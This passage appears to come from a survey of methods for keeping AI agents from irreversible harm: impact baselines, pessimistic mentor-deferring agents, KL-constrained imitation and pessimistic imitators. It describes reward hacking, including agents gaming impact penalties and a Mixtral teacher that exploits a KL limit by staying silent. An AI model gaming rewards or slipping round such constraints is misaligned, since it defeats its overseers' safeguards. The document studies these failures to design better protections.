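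Krakovna and colleagues show that the choice of baseline can also cause problems. If the baseline is the starting state, an agent in a sushi restaurant takes a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it. If the baseline is the world as it would be had the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from the belt then puts it back to break. They prefer to compare the actual state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at its last step, and they simulate further inaction from both states to catch delayed effects. In three simple grid worlds, relative reachability and attainable utility both performed well with this baseline. It still fails when the agent is driving on a winding road, because doing nothing would crash the car and so spilling coffee in it adds no penalty.

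The agent maximises its reward minus a multiple of the penalty, and that multiple determines whether it makes the omelette and spares the vase. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight multiples and kept the one that led to the best performance by the designer's true preferences, which the agent never saw. They therefore needed a judge to choose the multiple, though not to define the penalty. If the multiple is m, the pump opens the vial for any benefit above m/4 and kills the patient for any benefit above m/2.

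### Avoiding what has never happened

Cohen and Hutter propose an agent that avoids catastrophe without measuring reversibility or defining catastrophe. An event E is a set of histories, each ending in an action, and it happens when the agent's history enters that set. E can include histories whose final action will lead to disaster much later, even if nobody can recognise this at the time. For the pump with a minimum dose, E could be "a dose of 2 after 0,2".

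The agent has a prior probability for each of a countable set of world-models, and updates these probabilities as it observes. At each step:

1. It takes the most probable models, in order, until together they hold more than a share β of its belief.
2. It finds the policy whose expected reward is highest in the worst of these models.
3. It samples a world-model and a model of its mentor from its beliefs, and estimates from them what the mentor would earn. If this exceeds its own worst-case value by a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its policy.

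The safety theorem depends on one particular model. Let μ be the true environment, and let μ_E be a copy that behaves identically until E happens and then gives zero reward for ever. As long as E has never happened, the two models predict the same observations, so no evidence can count against μ_E in favour of μ. If β is high enough, μ_E stays among the models the agent considers. Causing E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either prefers another action or defers to the mentor. If w(μ_E) is the prior probability of μ_E, then

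P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/w(μ_E)

To keep the chance of failure below δ, the designer needs 1 − β to be at most δ · w(μ_E).

Suppose a model that takes n bits to describe has a prior of 2⁻ⁿ. If the true environment takes 20 bits to describe and the event adds 10, then for δ = 1% the agent may ignore only about one part in 100 billion of its belief. The mentor can loosen this limit by acting alone at first. If this raises the probability of the true environment to one half, the agent may ignore about one part in 200,000. Each further bit needed to describe the event halves the share of belief the agent may ignore.

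The theorem assumes that the set of models contains the true environment and every model within some limit on computing time and memory. A program must be able to check for E at each step within a related limit, so that μ_E belongs to the set too. The true rewards must also stay above some positive number, so that the agent never observes the zero reward it acts to avoid.

The agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability of deferring falls to zero, but Cohen and Hutter give no bound on how long this takes. They also have no tractable algorithm for the general case, because the agent would have to update its belief in an enormous set of models and plan against the worst of them.

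Whether an event has a precedent is a separate question from whether it is harmful. The first omelette and the first death are both unprecedented, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent leaves both to the mentor. Once the mentor has made an omelette, the agent may make the next one. Likewise, if the mentor has ever caused an overdose, the theorem no longer protects patients from overdoses in general. The theorem also doesn't rule out the mentor causing E in a situation that the agent has created, so the mentor has to be safe in those situations too.

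A pessimistic agent does not have to behave like its mentor. Cohen and Hutter give the example of a mentor who flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. Whatever the value of β, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. It can do this because both actions have precedents.

### Staying close to a learned model of a trusted policy

A possibly simpler approach is to let the agent maximise reward while staying close to what a trusted person would do. Developers of language models do something like this when they train a model by reinforcement learning but penalise it for departing from a base model that imitates text. The usual measure of departure is the KL divergence, the average of log(π(a)/b(a)) over the agent's own actions, where π is the agent's policy and b is the base policy. If the agent has any chance of taking an action that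 b never takes, the divergence is infinite. If b were a perfect copy of the trusted person, any finite limit on the divergence would therefore rule out everything that person never does.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this protection becomes unreliable when the base is a Bayesian prediction of the person. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor can't exclude actions that the person would never take. Suppose a doctor would never give the fatal dose, but the model of her gives it a probability of one in 1,000. An agent that is certain to give it then adds only about 10 bits of divergence, and only once.

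Their main theorem uses the construction from the precedent theorem, with the opposite effect. For every model of the trusted person, there is another that agrees with it until some event E and pursues the agent's reward after that. Until E happens, no data can tell the two apart. A policy with nearly the highest possible reward therefore becomes available after E, at a cost in bits of less than

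d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ)

K is the length of the shortest program that computes a given object, U is the agent's objective, v is the value the agent aims for, ξ is the probability that the predictor gave to the history so far, and d is a small constant. The penalty doesn't depend on how long the agent lives. More training data raises it only by making simple new events rarer, which happens extremely slowly because the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

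Cohen and colleagues tested part of this on Mixtral, a language model that played both a teacher and a student. Reinforcement learning rewarded the teacher when the student's replies sounded positive, and limited the teacher's total divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats per conversation (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With the 20-nat limit, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the scoring program rated as neutral, giving the teacher half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came at the start, and staying silent after that added little. The teacher was often silent even with the 10-nat limit. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour with a chance of about one in 22,000, and the researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would act this way. Another model rated the original teacher above the 20-nat one in 89% of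 comparisons.

The experiment shows that an agent can exploit a predictor that tends not to rule out simple behaviour. The theorem also relies on the highest-reward policies being simple, which the experiment doesn't confirm, because silence is simple for other reasons.

Their remedy is a pessimistic imitator. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any sufficiently likely model of the person assigns, and asks for help with whatever probability is left over. Suppose three models of the doctor give these probabilities:

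| Dose | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The imitator gives a dose of 1 half the time and otherwise asks. If the imitator's candidate models include the true one, it never gives any action a higher probability than the doctor does. So an agent within a given divergence of the imitator is also within that divergence of the doctor. With suitable settings, this holds throughout the agent's life with probability at least 1 − δ.

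The sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking is finite. This allows on the order of T^(2/3) requests in T steps, or 10,000 in a million, ignoring constants. Like the pessimistic agent, the ideal imitator is intractable. When catastrophe is possible, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend approximating the imitator with a few models.

### Combining the dynamics with a judge

A judge can specify which states are bad, which the dynamics alone do not determine. In the graph, she rules Pain and Dead unacceptable and Open acceptable. A learner that knows the dynamics can then work backwards from her verdicts to find the points of no return, as with the viability kernel.

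*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combines an external safety constraint with a requirement of reversibility while the agent is still exploring. Its algorithm starts from actions known to satisfy the constraint and assumes that the constraint varies smoothly, so that measurements in one place help predict safety nearby. The agent extends the safe set step by step and enters only states from which it can return. The constraint would exclude the painful overdose, and the need to return keeps the agent from getting stuck in a state that is harmless in itself.

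People can also judge reversibility directly. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains a classifier on their judgments, and the agent requests an intervention when the classifier predicts that the agent is stuck. Since an agent can't leave an irreversible situation by itself, the labels along a run change at most once. The halving search for a first bad dose therefore also works here, and it lets the paper label a run of 10,000 steps with about 14 questions.

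A judge can check the mentor's record before a precedent-based agent takes over, because the theorem does not protect against a kind of catastrophe that has already happened.

Irreversibility can also reduce the judge's work if she reviews only irreversible actions. Ferret reports that only about 1% of actions in Sokoban are irreversible, so she would give about a hundredth as many verdicts there. This restriction is safe only if every catastrophe permanently changes the state that the learner uses. In the graph, the judge would review the opening of the vial and the fatal dose, but not the painful dose.
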